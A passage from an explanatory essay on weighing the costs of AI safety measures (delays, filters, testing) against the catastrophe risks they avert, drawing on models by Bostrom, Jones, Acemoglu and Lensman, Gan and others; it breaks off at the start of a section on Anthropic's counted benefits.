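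The 5% has to be a loss of research speed, and cutting inputs by 5% usually slows research by less than 5%. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models an AI lab whose research speed rises with the square root of the computing power it uses. If the lab moves 5% of its research computing to safety checks, research slows by about 2.5%, or nine days a year.

Growth in computing power makes lost time easier to recover. In Gan's scenario, computing power doubles every six months, so research speed doubles in a year even without the added speed from better models. By December the lab can redo January's lost work in half the time, so a 5% loss of speed throughout the year leaves it 13 days behind instead of 18.

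Some rules delay a project more than the average loss of productivity suggests. If everything else has to wait for a two-week security review, the project loses two weeks, even if the review takes very little of anyone's working time.

### One-off delays, lasting slowdowns and restricted uses

A temporary slowdown delays every later result by the same amount, while a permanent one delays each result more than the one before. The table gives the undiscounted cost of a 5% slowdown for a hypothetical new AI capability worth $100 billion a year to the public from the day it arrives.

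| Arrival at full speed | Delay if the rule lasts one year | Cost | Delay if the rule is permanent | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In 1 year | 18 days | $5 billion | 19 days | $5 billion |
| In 5 years | 18 days | $5 billion | 96 days | $26 billion |
| In 10 years | 18 days | $5 billion | 192 days | $53 billion |

Restricting some uses of a model does not delay the others. If a filter blocks requests that account for 1% of a model's $100 billion annual value, it costs at most $1 billion a year, and less if the people affected can apply for an exemption or use another tool. But the cost lasts as long as the filter does, and it may fall mainly on a small group such as vaccine researchers.

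Developers can measure some of these costs directly. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic reported that filters of the kind it uses against weapons requests added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model. They also raised the share of ordinary traffic that the model refused by 0.38 percentage points. A successor in 2026 refused only 0.05% of traffic and needed far less computing. The extra computing costs society as well as the developer, because someone else could have used the chips. When the model refuses a harmless request, most people lose only the time it takes to rephrase it, but a few may have to give up a project.

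The cost of safety testing is harder to isolate because developers test a model while they are still finishing it. The delay is only the number of weeks by which testing postpones the release.

### Why delay might be very expensive

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) points out in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that 170,000 people die every day. If advanced AI would eventually end almost all disease and aging, and a 5% slowdown this year delays that by 18 days, 3.1 million people would die during the delay, most of whom AI would have saved. At $10 million per life, 3.1 million deaths amount to a loss of $31 trillion, more than the IMF's highest estimate of the output lost to COVID-19. If AI would prevent only 1% of deaths, the same delay costs $310 billion.

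*Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that anyone who takes the danger of AI seriously should take its benefits seriously too. Most accounts of how AI could kill everyone assume an extraordinarily capable system, and a system that capable could also cure aging or make billions of people rich. The essay argues that a year's delay would be worth accepting to cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but a decade's delay would not be worth accepting to cut it by one point. It says a decade's delay would lead to nearly a billion deaths. At the present death rate, the figure would be about 620 million, even assuming that AI would have prevented every death.

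The symmetry applies to what AI could do, not to how soon patients would benefit. New treatments need clinical trials, factories and hospitals. If those turn out to be the bottleneck, an AI system that arrives 18 days later might not delay the cure at all.

### Counting future people

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, began with an even larger cost of delay. He supposed that an advanced civilization could settle the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies around our own, which has roughly 10¹³ stars. If ten billion people lived around each star, the population would be 10²³ at any one time, and each second of delay in settling the supercluster would lose more than 10¹³ potential lives. If computers could run human minds, the loss would be about 10²⁹ potential lives a second.

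Bostrom nevertheless concluded that people who count all future lives equally should put safety ahead of speed whenever the two conflict. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades wastes a tiny fraction of the possible future, while extinction loses all of it. Because one percent of a billion years is ten million years, he wrote that reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over ten million years.

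*Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* disputes this for AI. An asteroid that killed everyone might leave the galaxy empty, but AI systems that killed everyone could settle it themselves. On this view, the loss would be eight billion lives, but not necessarily the vast future. The essay also expresses doubt that anyone can predict the effects of a policy over a billion years. The first objection works only for people who would value a civilization of machines about as much as a human one. The second is harder to dismiss, but extinction is an unusual case because its main long-term effect on humanity is easy to predict.

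Bostrom pointed out in 2003 that the balance between extinction risk and delay changes for people who care only about those already alive. If those alive today will die within decades anyway, extinction would take about 40 years of life from each of them, which is terrible but comparable to other great tragedies. If technology might let them live much longer, there is a reason to develop it quickly, because they have to survive until it arrives.

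### Counting people alive now

Bostrom's 2026 paper turns that thought into a model of when to launch superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, if the only aim is to give the present population as many years of life as possible. The average person has about 40 years left. Bostrom assumes that after a successful launch, medicine would hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old today, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of 1,400 years. In the model, a failed launch kills everyone at once.

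If the only choice is to launch now or never, launching gives the longer average life when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

where x is the probability that the launch kills everyone. The condition holds for any x below 97%. If a successful launch would add only 20 years to the 40, the limit is 33%.

The model becomes more informative when the launch can wait. Let m₀ be the annual death rate before launch (1/40), m₁ the rate after a successful one (1/1,400), and p₀ the risk of a launch today. Safety work reduces the risk at a continuous rate r, so that after t years it is p₀e^(−rt). The expected remaining years of life are

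E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t)) / m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt)) / m₁

The first term is the life people have before the launch, and the second is the life they can expect after it if they live to see it. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best delay:

t* = (1/r) × ln[ p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁) ]

or no delay if this is negative. It pays to wait for as long as another year of safety work lowers the risk of the launch by more than the chance of dying in that year and missing a launch that would have gone well. The risk at which waiting stops paying is (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r), which gives the last column below. The delays are from the tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

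| Yearly fall in risk | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% | Waiting stops paying at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years | 69% |
| 10% | None | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 19% |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 3.4% |
| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 1.0% |

The longest delays come when the initial risk is high and safety progress is slow, but not very slow. A short wait is enough if progress is fast, and if it is very slow, waiting reduces the risk too little to justify the deaths that occur during the delay. When risk falls by 10% a year, the best time to launch in the model is when the chance of killing everyone is 19% (last column).

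Bostrom then adds further considerations one at a time. For an initial risk of 50% that falls by 10% a year, discounting future years at 3% lengthens the delay from 9.4 to 11.3 years. If life after the launch is also twice as good, the delay falls to 6.7 years. Most people would refuse to stake their life on a coin flip that might double it, and allowing for this raises the delay to 8.4 years.

Bostrom expects safety progress to be fastest just after superintelligence exists, when researchers can study the actual system and use it in their work. In one scenario, the system is five years away and risk falls by 5% a year until then. Once it exists, risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, 25% for the next year, and then more slowly. The best pause before deployment is 3.6 months if a launch today would carry a 5% risk, 9.4 months at 20%, and 1.3 years at 50%.

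If the planner could also shorten the five years of development, her best choice in the model would often be to do so and then pause. Bostrom sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This advice depends on the burst of safety progress after arrival, which is assumed rather than measured.

Under the formula, the best launch date also depends on how many years a person has left to live. With an initial risk of 20% falling by 10% a year, someone with 60 years left should want to wait four years. Someone with ten years left should want to launch at once, even at a risk of 48%. Bostrom concludes that the old and the sick generally have reason to prefer an earlier launch, and that giving extra weight to the worst off would shorten the delay further.

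### Replies to Bostrom

The mathematician Olle Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that the calculation leaves out future generations, although many people alive today care about them. He also thinks hardly anyone would accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 in return for living to 1,000. His main complaint is that Bostrom never mentions consent. Haggstrom would want a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone launched superintelligence.

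Other critics replied under the online version of the paper. Jan Kulveit argued that counting life-years leaves out things people want, such as happy lives for their children or a world that doesn't end. Oliver Habryka said that the same reasoning would have led earlier generations to gamble humanity's survival on slim chances of immortality. Another commenter pointed out that failure could be worse than death, for example if a few people used AI to dominate everyone else forever.

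Bostrom replied that he was working out what one moral view implies, and that he does not consider that view the whole truth. He agreed that concern for one's children favors a later date, but noted that concern for one's parents favors an earlier one. He also accepted that progress in longevity medicine without superintelligence would justify waiting longer.

Two of the assumptions strongly affect the formula's result. Throughout the table, the initial risk is 20% and falls by 10% a year, and only what the planner values or expects varies.

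| What the planner maximizes | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Life-years of people alive now, if success gives them 1,400 years | 8 months | 19% |
| Life-years of people alive now, if success gives them 60 years | 11 years | 6.4% |
| Humanity's chance of survival, if other dangers carry a 0.1% annual risk of extinction | 29 years | 0.9% |

The last row uses a rule from Binder's earlier model, *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, under which waiting is worthwhile as long as safety improves faster than risk from other sources builds up. Binder was surprised at how easily launching with a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. This happens when the other dangers are larger. If they carry a 0.5% annual risk, the best delay falls to 14 years and the risk at launch rises to 4.5%.

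Someone who accepts all of Bostrom's estimates of risk and safety progress can still want to wait decades longer than he calculates. Changing the numbers would not answer Haggstrom's point about consent, which is about who may take the gamble, however good the odds are.

### What waiting can buy

In Bostrom's basic model, delay helps because safety work continues. It can also help people find out whether a system is dangerous before they have to commit to it.

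Suppose a release would bring the public $50 billion of benefits, but there is a 5% chance that the model has a flaw, in which case it brings no benefits and does $600 billion of damage. Releasing it now is worth

0.95 × $50 billion − 0.05 × $600 billion = $17.5 billion

Three months of testing would cost $5 billion in benefits and reveal any flaw. The developer would then release the model only if it was sound, for an expected benefit of 0.95 × $45 billion, or about $43 billion. That is $25 billion better than releasing immediately, even though an immediate release would also do more good than harm on average. If the tests caught only half of the flaws, waiting would still be $10 billion better.

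The advantage of testing first depends on the damage being hard to reverse. If the developer could withdraw a flawed model after $60 billion of damage, releasing now would be worth $44.5 billion, and the tests would no longer be worth the wait. Withdrawal is often impossible, though. A developer can switch off a model on its own servers, but it can't recall one whose files the public has downloaded. Even when a model can be withdrawn, doing so can't undo damage such as a pandemic.

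Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, apply this idea to a whole economy. Each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one whose quality grows faster. There is some probability μ that the new technology will lead to a disaster, which would arrive at a rate λ per year. A sector that has already switched when the disaster strikes is unable to switch back with probability η, and it then suffers damage of δ times its output. If the technology suits every sector equally well, a planner should let a sector switch only when

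Q_N − Q_O > μλη × [ Q_O / (ρ − g_O) + (δ − 1) × Q_N / (ρ − g_N) ]

Here Q_O and Q_N are the outputs with the old and new technologies, g_O and g_N their growth rates, and ρ the discount rate. The left side is the extra output this year. The right side is the annual chance that a disaster traps the sector, times what the sector would lose from then on.

Suppose the new technology doubles output from 1 to 2 and raises its growth rate from 1% to 3%, the discount rate is 5%, μ is 20%, λ is 10% and η is 50%. Sectors should then switch if a disaster would do less damage than 1.75 times their output, while the others should wait and learn. Each year without a disaster makes one less likely, and after ten such years μ has fallen from 20% to 8.4%. That alone raises the limit from 1.75 to 3.1, so more sectors can switch. Adoption is gradual at first and usually speeds up as people become confident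 that no disaster is coming.

Faster growth can be a reason for slower adoption. If the new technology grows at 4% a year instead of 3%, the initial limit in the example falls from 1.75 to about 1.4. Potential damage grows with the technology's abilities, and when most of the benefits lie far in the future, a short delay loses only a small share of them.

In this model, private companies adopt the technology too quickly if they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of AI-made disinformation, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media companies. A tax set separately for each sector could correct this. If governments can't set such taxes, they can still help by banning the technology in the sectors where it could do the most harm until the risk of disaster is low enough.

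Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns about AI's harms at the same speed however many sectors have adopted it. The economist Joshua Gans, in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, shows that their conclusion depends on this assumption. If people discover harms only by using AI, faster adoption reveals them sooner, which favors speed, especially when adoption is reversible. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* likewise argues from history that aircraft, elevators and anesthesia became safer because people used them widely and fixed what went wrong.

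The better assumption depends on the harm. If a chatbot gives bad medical advice, its millions of users will quickly find out, and the developer can correct it. For a harm that kills millions the first time it happens, learning from use may come too late, so laboratory tests or a release to a few thousand people are better sources of evidence.

### When waiting lowers the risk

Waiting doesn't by itself make AI safer. Gan distinguishes the danger of operating a model, which continues every month the model is in use, from the danger of training a stronger one, which recurs with each stronger model however slowly the lab proceeds. Slowing down adds months of the first danger, and it reduces the second only if someone uses the time to make later models safer.

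This can be put as a condition. Let H be the total hazard still ahead (the monthly chances of catastrophe, added up), c the fraction of it that one extra month of safety work removes, and h the hazard of living through that month. Waiting lowers the risk if

c × H > h

In an example Gan takes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, racing at full speed carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, or an H of 1.39. If the extra month carries a hazard of 1%, safety work that month has to remove more than 0.7% of the remaining hazard. In Gan's scenario, a lab that puts all its computing into safety removes far more than this, halving the hazard every 2.9 months. That rate is based on the group's judgments, and Gan stresses that nobody has measured how much hazard safety research removes.

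Gan also estimates what customers would lose. In one version, where safety research is much less productive than the group's judgments imply, the lab first does only safety research, then develops at full speed while continuing that research. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 8%, and customers lose all of the value they would have received in the first two years and 13% of the value over five years. If safety research is as productive as the group thinks, 7.5 months of it at the start are enough to meet Gan's limits on risk and delay, and customers lose 4.1% of the five-year value. These losses are modelled, but they suggest that better evidence about safety research would itself reduce how much value customers lose to precautions.

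The work also has to carry over to later systems, and decision-makers have to be willing to act on the results. A pause by one developer may achieve little if careless rivals continue. Bostrom writes that a pause could also backfire if it comes too early and discredits later warnings, pushes development into secret or military programs, or becomes a permanent ban. If chips and algorithms keep improving while training is on hold, the end of the pause could bring a sudden jump in capability that is more dangerous than steady progress.

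## Comparing the risk avoided with the cost

A safety measure pays for itself if the damage it averts, on average, exceeds what it costs. If the probability of a catastrophe is p₀ without the measure and p₁ with it, the condition is

(p₀ − p₁) × D > C

where D is the damage and C is the cost. Dividing C by D gives the break-even risk reduction, the smallest cut in probability that justifies the cost.

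A program's cost should be compared with the amount of risk it removes, not with the total risk. Suppose one catastrophe has a 5% chance of happening, and a program could lower it to 4.99%. Another, equally damaging, has a 0.1% chance, and a program of the same cost could halve it. The second program removes five times as much risk (0.05 percentage points against 0.01), although the first catastrophe is 50 times as likely.

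If a measure comes in steps, each step should avert more in expected damages than it costs. Suppose testing costs $4.2 billion a month, and the first month would cut the probability of a $20 trillion catastrophe by 0.05 percentage points and the second by another 0.01. The first month averts $10 billion of expected damages, but the second averts only $2 billion. The developer should therefore stop after the first month, even though the two months together avert $12 billion for $8.4 billion.

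### A month's delay

A developer with $50 billion in yearly revenue takes in about $4.2 billion a month. Suppose a month's delay defers that amount and might prevent an event that does $20 trillion of damage, about midway between the IMF's two estimates of the output lost to COVID-19. The break-even cut is

$4.2 billion / $20 trillion = 0.00021

or about 0.02 percentage points. The delay is worth its cost if it would prevent the event about once in 4,800 tries. If users' benefits are ten times revenue, the delay costs $42 billion and the break-even cut is 0.2 points, or once in 480 tries.

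Whether a month's delay can achieve this depends on the initial risk. If the chance of the event is 1%, the delay has to remove 2% of that risk in the first case and 20% in the second. If the chance is only 0.1%, the delay can't be worth its cost in the second case, even if it removes the risk completely.

The example treats deferred revenue as lost. If the model would sell for a year whenever it came out, the developer would receive the same $50 billion one month later and lose only the interest, about $0.4 billion at 10% a year. The example also ignores the cost of running the model and the rival products users could turn to in the meantime, both of which lower the true cost to society. On the other hand, a delay may hold up every later model too, and it may barely reduce the risk if a careless rival releases something similar. But the benefit could be larger than the example suggests,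 because it counts only one kind of catastrophe and the month of testing might make several less likely.

### Asking what would have to be true

A break-even figure is most useful when nobody knows how much a measure would reduce the risk. RAND, an American research institute, applied this reasoning to AI in an October 2025 report by Brian Jackson and David Frelinger, *Valuing and Assessing Prevention and Preparedness for Potential Artificial Intelligence Disasters*. They consider when the benefits of preventing, mitigating or responding to AI risks would justify the costs, for events ranging from industrial accidents to extinction.

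The answer varies greatly over that range. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled Windows computers around the world. A later RAND paper puts the cost at about $13 billion. To break even, a safeguard that costs $1 billion a year would have to cut the annual probability of such an outage by 7.7 percentage points. Against a $20 trillion catastrophe, it would need to cut the probability by only 0.005 percentage points. That smaller cut is much easier to achieve but almost impossible to check, because no record could show a change of one in 20,000. For outages, a few decades of records might show whether they had become rarer.

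In the later paper, Jackson also argues that safeguards can help a country or company overtake a competitor that adopted advanced AI first. Suppose AI brings the leader $100 billion of benefits a year and causes accidents that cost it $99 billion. A follower with the same benefits and 5% lower accident costs gains about $6 billion a year, compared with the leader's $1 billion, and will eventually pull ahead. This gives a developer or government a selfish reason to pay for safeguards, provided it bears the cost of the accidents itself.

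### From COVID-19 to AI

Jones applies the comparison to a whole economy in his paper on how much to spend to reduce the risk of extinction from AI. During the pandemic, Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP by working, traveling and shopping less in response to a disease that killed about 0.3% of people. Many experts think AI has at least a 0.3% chance of killing everyone in the next decade or two, so he suggests similar spending could be worthwhile.

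The analogy is loose, because the 0.3% is the mortality that remained after people took precautions, while the rule should be applied to the deaths that the precautions prevented. Still, 4% of GDP was about $3,400 per person. At $10 million per life, spending that much is worthwhile if it saves one person in 2,900. Jones also doesn't treat 4% as the right amount. In 2020, he and two colleagues estimated that Americans would give up 28% of GDP to avoid the pandemic's deaths, assuming a mortality rate of 0.44%.

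In his second argument, he values a life at $10 million, so each person would pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk of death. Spread over 20 years, this is $5,000 a year, or roughly 5% of GDP per person. That is the most they should pay to remove the whole risk, and they should pay less if the money removes only part of it.

In the model, a typical person has one period, usually ten years, in which to spend money on safety. At the end of it AI may kill everyone. More spending lowers that risk but leaves less to consume, and the best amount is reached when the last dollar buys just enough extra chance of survival to justify giving it up. Jones writes this as

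s / (1 − s) = η × δ × v

where s is the share of income that goes to safety, δ is the risk, and v is the value of the person's remaining life as a multiple of a year's consumption. The effectiveness of spending, η, is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. A $10 million life is worth about 180 times the average American's consumption of $56,000. With a risk of 1% and an η of 0.01, the right side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, so s is about 1.8%.

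For the full calculation, he assumes that each extra dollar removes less risk than the one before, and that no amount of money can remove all of it. In the baseline case, the initial risk is 1%, and spending could eliminate at most half of it. Spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of this avoidable part, or 0.25 percentage points. The table gives the model's optimal spending in each year of the decade and the risk that remains.

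| Case | Share of GDP per year | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Spending can eliminate at most 20% of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the avoidable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% | 0.56% |

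Jones also ran 10 million simulations with inputs drawn from wide ranges, including an initial risk between zero and 2%. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65% of the simulations and zero in 33%, mostly those with a low risk and ineffective spending. When he raised the upper limit on the risk to 10%, the average rose to 20.7%. Stanford's business school quotes him as calling the paper's numbers "really shockingly large" (Stanford GSB, 2026).

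### Testing the 15.8%

The baseline result in the March 2025 version of the paper fails the break-even test. Spending 15.8% of GDP per person ($56,000) every year for ten years costs about $88,000 per person. It lowers the risk by 0.33 percentage points, worth $33,000 at $10 million per life. Even the first $56,000 of that spending costs more than it is worth, since it removes 0.25 points of risk, worth $25,000.

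The reason seems to be that the model compares the risk reduction from ten years of spending with the consumption given up in one year, which would produce the published figures. If the cost covers all ten years, the best amount to spend is zero in most of the simulations and in the baseline case, where it stays at zero unless the initial risk is above about 2.4%. The simpler estimate of 1.8% has the same problem, because it represents a total of $1,000 per person, which is 1.8% of one year's consumption but only 0.18% a year over a decade.

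Large spending on AI safety could still be worthwhile after the correction. People would still pay $100,000 to remove a 1% risk, and safety is very expensive in the baseline. If spending 1% of consumption a year for ten years could remove the avoidable half a percentage point of risk, it would cost $5,600 per person and be worth $50,000. Whether the spending is worthwhile depends on how much risk each dollar removes, which nobody has measured for AI.

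### A discussant's objections

In his 2025 conference response, *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, praised the paper as "admirably bold" and said that economists shouldn't abandon important problems for lack of data. But he doubted the parallel with COVID-19, which caused identifiable deaths and prompted precautions with a known cost. With AI, the danger is more speculative and it is less clear what the money would buy. He also offered a comparison with climate change, whose probabilities are better understood and on which the United States spends roughly 0.6–1.2% of GDP.

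Lashkari also questioned the probabilities. In the survey of 2,778 AI researchers that Jones cites, the median estimate of extinction risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording. People tend to overstate small probabilities and to give more weight to dangers they can easily imagine. Some critics also accuse the survey's organizers of framing the questions around extinction. These biases could be large, but the baseline risk of 1% is already a fifth or a tenth of the survey's medians.

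A more damaging objection is that safety is hard to buy separately from AI development. Most proposals for reducing the risk also affect how companies develop AI, so any progress they delay must be counted against them. The model assumes that people pay for safety out of their income, and that AI raises this income at the same speed however much they spend. Lashkari pointed out that all investment in AI was then about 1% of American GDP. Spending 15.8% of GDP on safety each year would have been about 16 times as much, and it is hard to see what that money could have bought.

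He listed several other omissions. AI could cause catastrophes that don't kill anyone, such as mass unemployment or an extreme concentration of power. Society might regard extinction as worse than the sum of the individual deaths. A planner who distrusts her estimates of the risk might use the worst plausible one instead of an average. The planner here also chooses a level of spending only once, whereas in reality she would learn about the danger as AI developed, as in Acemoglu and Lensman's model of adoption.

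### How much risk is faster growth worth?

The spending model assumes that AI is coming. In an earlier paper, *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asked whether to use AI at all if it would make people much richer but might kill them. The answer depends on how quickly the benefit of extra income shrinks as people get richer, which economists describe with a number, γ (gamma). If γ is 1, every doubling of income adds the same amount to a person's well-being. If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and if γ is 3, a quarter as much.

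In his first model, each year of using AI raises consumption by 10% and carries the same risk of extinction. A year of life in the United States is worth about six times a year's consumption. If the annual risk is 1%, the expected loss from another year of AI is equivalent to 6% of consumption, which is less than the 10% gain, so the year is worth having. If the risk is 2%, the loss is 12% and people should stop using AI at once.

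At an extinction risk of 1% a year, people should continue until life is worth ten times consumption. When γ is 1, that takes 40 years, by which time they are 55 times richer and have run a one-in-three risk of extinction. When γ is 2, it takes 4.5 years, by which time they are 57% richer and have run a 4% risk.

Rich and poor people would disagree about this gamble. If γ is 2, someone who consumes half the American average values a year of life at 2.5 times their annual consumption, while someone who consumes twice the average values it at 13 times theirs. At a 1% annual risk, the poorer person would want to go ahead and the richer one would refuse.

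In the second model, the entire risk of extinction comes when people first use the AI. If they survive, consumption grows at 10% a year instead of 2%. Jones calculated the highest risk worth accepting, then repeated the calculation for AI that makes everyone infinitely rich immediately and for AI that also halves the death rate.

| Value of γ | 10% growth | Infinite income | 10% growth and half the death rate |
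|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% |

Infinite income adds little well-being when γ is 2 or more, because well-being then has an upper limit. With γ at 2, an average American is at 6 on a scale where death is 0 and infinite income is 7. They would accept a one-in-seven (14%) risk of death to move from 6 to 7 at once. But ordinary growth would close part of the gap anyway, which halves the acceptable risk to 7.1%.

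Longer life doesn't lose its value in the same way, so halving the death rate raises the acceptable risk to more than a quarter. Longer life is also the main benefit in Bostrom's timing model. Halving the death rate also reverses the effect of caring more about the future. In the infinite-income case with γ at 2, a much lower discount rate reduces the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1%. If AI also halves the death rate, the lower discount rate raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, because many later generations would live longer too.

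Economists don't agree on γ. Jones considers values of 1 or less unappealing because they would justify almost any gamble for infinite income, and much of the economic literature uses values above 1. Lashkari pointed to evidence for lower values from studies of the value of a statistical life. In most of them, this value rises by 5–10% when income rises by 10%, which implies a γ of 0.3–0.8. If γ were 2, it would rise by about 22%. Low values of γ would put the acceptable risk above 35%. However, the studies concern small risks and ordinary differences in income, so they may be a poor guide to how people would value enormous riches.

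The model leaves out the possibility of making AI safer before using it. It also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population, though Jones notes that many people would consider the first worse.

The declining value of income also affects the cost of smaller disasters. A loss of $20 trillion in one year is about 18% of the world's output. If γ is 2 and everyone loses the same share, it does as much harm as $24 trillion lost in small amounts. A break-even calculation that counts every dollar equally therefore underestimates the value of prevention, especially when the disaster is worse or falls mainly on the poor.

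### What governments should pay

Shulman and Thornley ask whether the US government should fund programs against engineered pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters. They combine the philosopher Toby Ord's risk estimates for the next century: 10% for AI, 3% for pandemics and 5% for nuclear war. If the three risks are independent and constant over time, the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people is about 1.85% per decade. An average American would then have about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, around ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

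They estimate that the programs would cost less than $400 billion over a decade and lower the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. A catastrophe that killed five billion people would kill at least five ninths of the world's population, so this reduction would save about 181,500 American lives on average. They value each life at $7 million, the lowest of the Department of Transportation's figures, which gives a total of $1.27 trillion. Discounting this for ten years at 7%, the highest rate in the federal guidance they cite, leaves $646 billion. The benefits therefore exceed the cost even on unfavorable assumptions. With a reduction of 0.5 percentage points, $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate, the benefits are over 20 times the cost.

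The estimated risk reduction of 0.1 percentage points is the weakest part of the argument. To defend it, Shulman and Thornley ask the reader to imagine a large set of worlds that fit what we know about ours, and they judge that the programs would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. This is their opinion, but the programs would break even at a reduction of only 0.06 points, so they could still be worth funding if the estimate is somewhat too high. The case for the pandemic programs is better supported. A pandemic as bad as COVID-19 happens about once a century and costs the United States about $16 trillion. Cutting its annual probability from 1% to 0.8% is therefore worth $32 billion a year, which is more than those programs cost.

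Pandemic programs account for about $300 billion of the $320 billion in listed costs, and AI safety and governance programs for at most $10 billion. On the same unfavorable assumptions, the AI spending pays for itself if it lowers the decade's risk by 0.0015 percentage points. Ord's estimate of a 10% risk from AI per century is roughly 1% per decade, so the AI programs would need to remove about 0.15% of that risk to break even.

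This is far more optimistic about safety spending than Jones's baseline, in which cutting the risk by 0.25 percentage points costs a year of income. At $56,000 per person, that is about $74 trillion per percentage point for the whole United States. Shulman and Thornley's programs cost at most $4 trillion per point. If a catastrophe would kill everyone, removing one point of risk is worth $33 trillion to Americans at $10 million per life. The spending is therefore worthwhile at Shulman and Thornley's cost but not at Jones's, and neither cost is based on evidence about AI.

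Whether a program is worth its cost can also depend on who pays. If the United States alone spent $1 trillion to lower the risk by 0.1 points, the cost would exceed the benefit to Americans, which is $646 billion on the unfavorable assumptions. The program would be worthwhile for a group of countries that shared the cost, because it would make their citizens safer too.

### Several catastrophes at once

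The break-even rule works for one measure at a time, as long as the measure is small compared with the economy. Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, showed that it can fail for large measures. Their simplest example has two catastrophes, each of which will certainly halve future income unless society averts it. Averting either one costs 35% of income now and 35% later. Income starts at 1, γ is 2, and well-being is minus the sum of 1/income in the two periods, so a number closer to zero is better.

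| Policy | Income now | Income later | Well-being |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avert neither | 1 | 0.25 | −5.00 |
| Avert one | 0.65 | 0.325 | −4.62 |
| Avert both | 0.42 | 0.42 | −4.73 |

Society would give up as much as 40% of its income to avert either catastrophe alone, so each project, at a cost of 35%, passes a cost-benefit test on its own. Yet the best policy is to avert only one, because paying for the first makes society poorer and any further sacrifice harder to bear. Society would give up at most 60% of its income to avert both. Going from 40% to 60% takes a third of the income that would remain after the first 40%, and a third is less than the 35% that the second project costs.

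Other dangers can also make prevention more valuable. Without the second catastrophe, society would pay only 33% to avert the first. The second will make people poor, so they have more reason to protect their remaining income.

Choosing the most valuable project first and then considering the others can lead to the wrong policy. In another of Martin and Pindyck's examples, society faces three catastrophes. If it can avert only one, it should avert the first, but the best policy overall is to avert the second and third and accept the first. A planner who began by choosing the first would never reach that policy, so planners have to compare combinations of projects.

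A delay by a single AI developer seldom costs enough to change what other protection people can afford. Even $42 billion, let alone $4.2 billion, is tiny next to the world's output. Spending 15.8% of GDP on AI safety would affect other protection, and governments would have to plan for pandemics and nuclear war at the same time. Many small programs can also add up to a large one, even if each would be justified on its own.

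### Changing the inputs by a factor of ten

The net gain from a small measure depends on four numbers. Suppose a catastrophe has a 1% probability and would do $20 trillion of damage, and that a month's delay removes 10% of the risk at a cost of $4.2 billion. The delay averts $20 billion of expected damages, for a net gain of $15.8 billion. The table shows how the net gain changes when one number is changed at a time.

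| Input | Starting value | Net gain at a tenth of that value | Net gain at ten times that value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the catastrophe | 1% | −$2.2 billion | $196 billion |
| Share of the risk that the delay removes | 10% | −$2.2 billion | $196 billion |
| Damage | $20 trillion | −$2.2 billion | $196 billion |
| Cost of the delay | $4.2 billion | $19.6 billion | −$22 billion |

A tenfold error in the probability, the damage, the cost or the share of risk removed can change whether the delay is worthwhile, and errors of that size are easy to make. The high end of Anthropic's estimates for novel biological and chemical weapons was 400 times the low end. Developers usually know the cost better than the other three quantities, but it can still rise tenfold if the calculation includes the benefits users lose to the delay. If the developer accepts the starting values for probability,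 damage and cost, the delay is worthwhile if a month's work would remove more than about 2% of the risk.

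## How AI developers have made the comparison

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to making this comparison publicly. In each Risk Report, due every three to six months, Anthropic must explain whether it believes that benefits justify the risks it has identified and, if so, why. The policy doesn't prescribe a method or require a numerical estimate.

In the first report, in February 2026, Anthropic concluded that its AI development and deployment so far "pass a societal cost-benefit test". It rated the risk as low or very low for each of its four priority threats: sabotage by AI models, automated research that dangerously speeds up technology, known types of chemical and biological weapons, and new types of these weapons. It then argued that building some of the world's most capable models puts it in a position to do beneficial things. Anthropic did not add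 up the risks or put a value on the benefits.

This argument is reasonable when the risks are tiny, because almost any benefit will outweigh them. Anthropic noted that it may have to rely more on its account of the benefits if the risks rise. But, as the first section showed, a low risk rating doesn't mean that the expected damages are small in dollars.

### What Anthropic counts as a benefit

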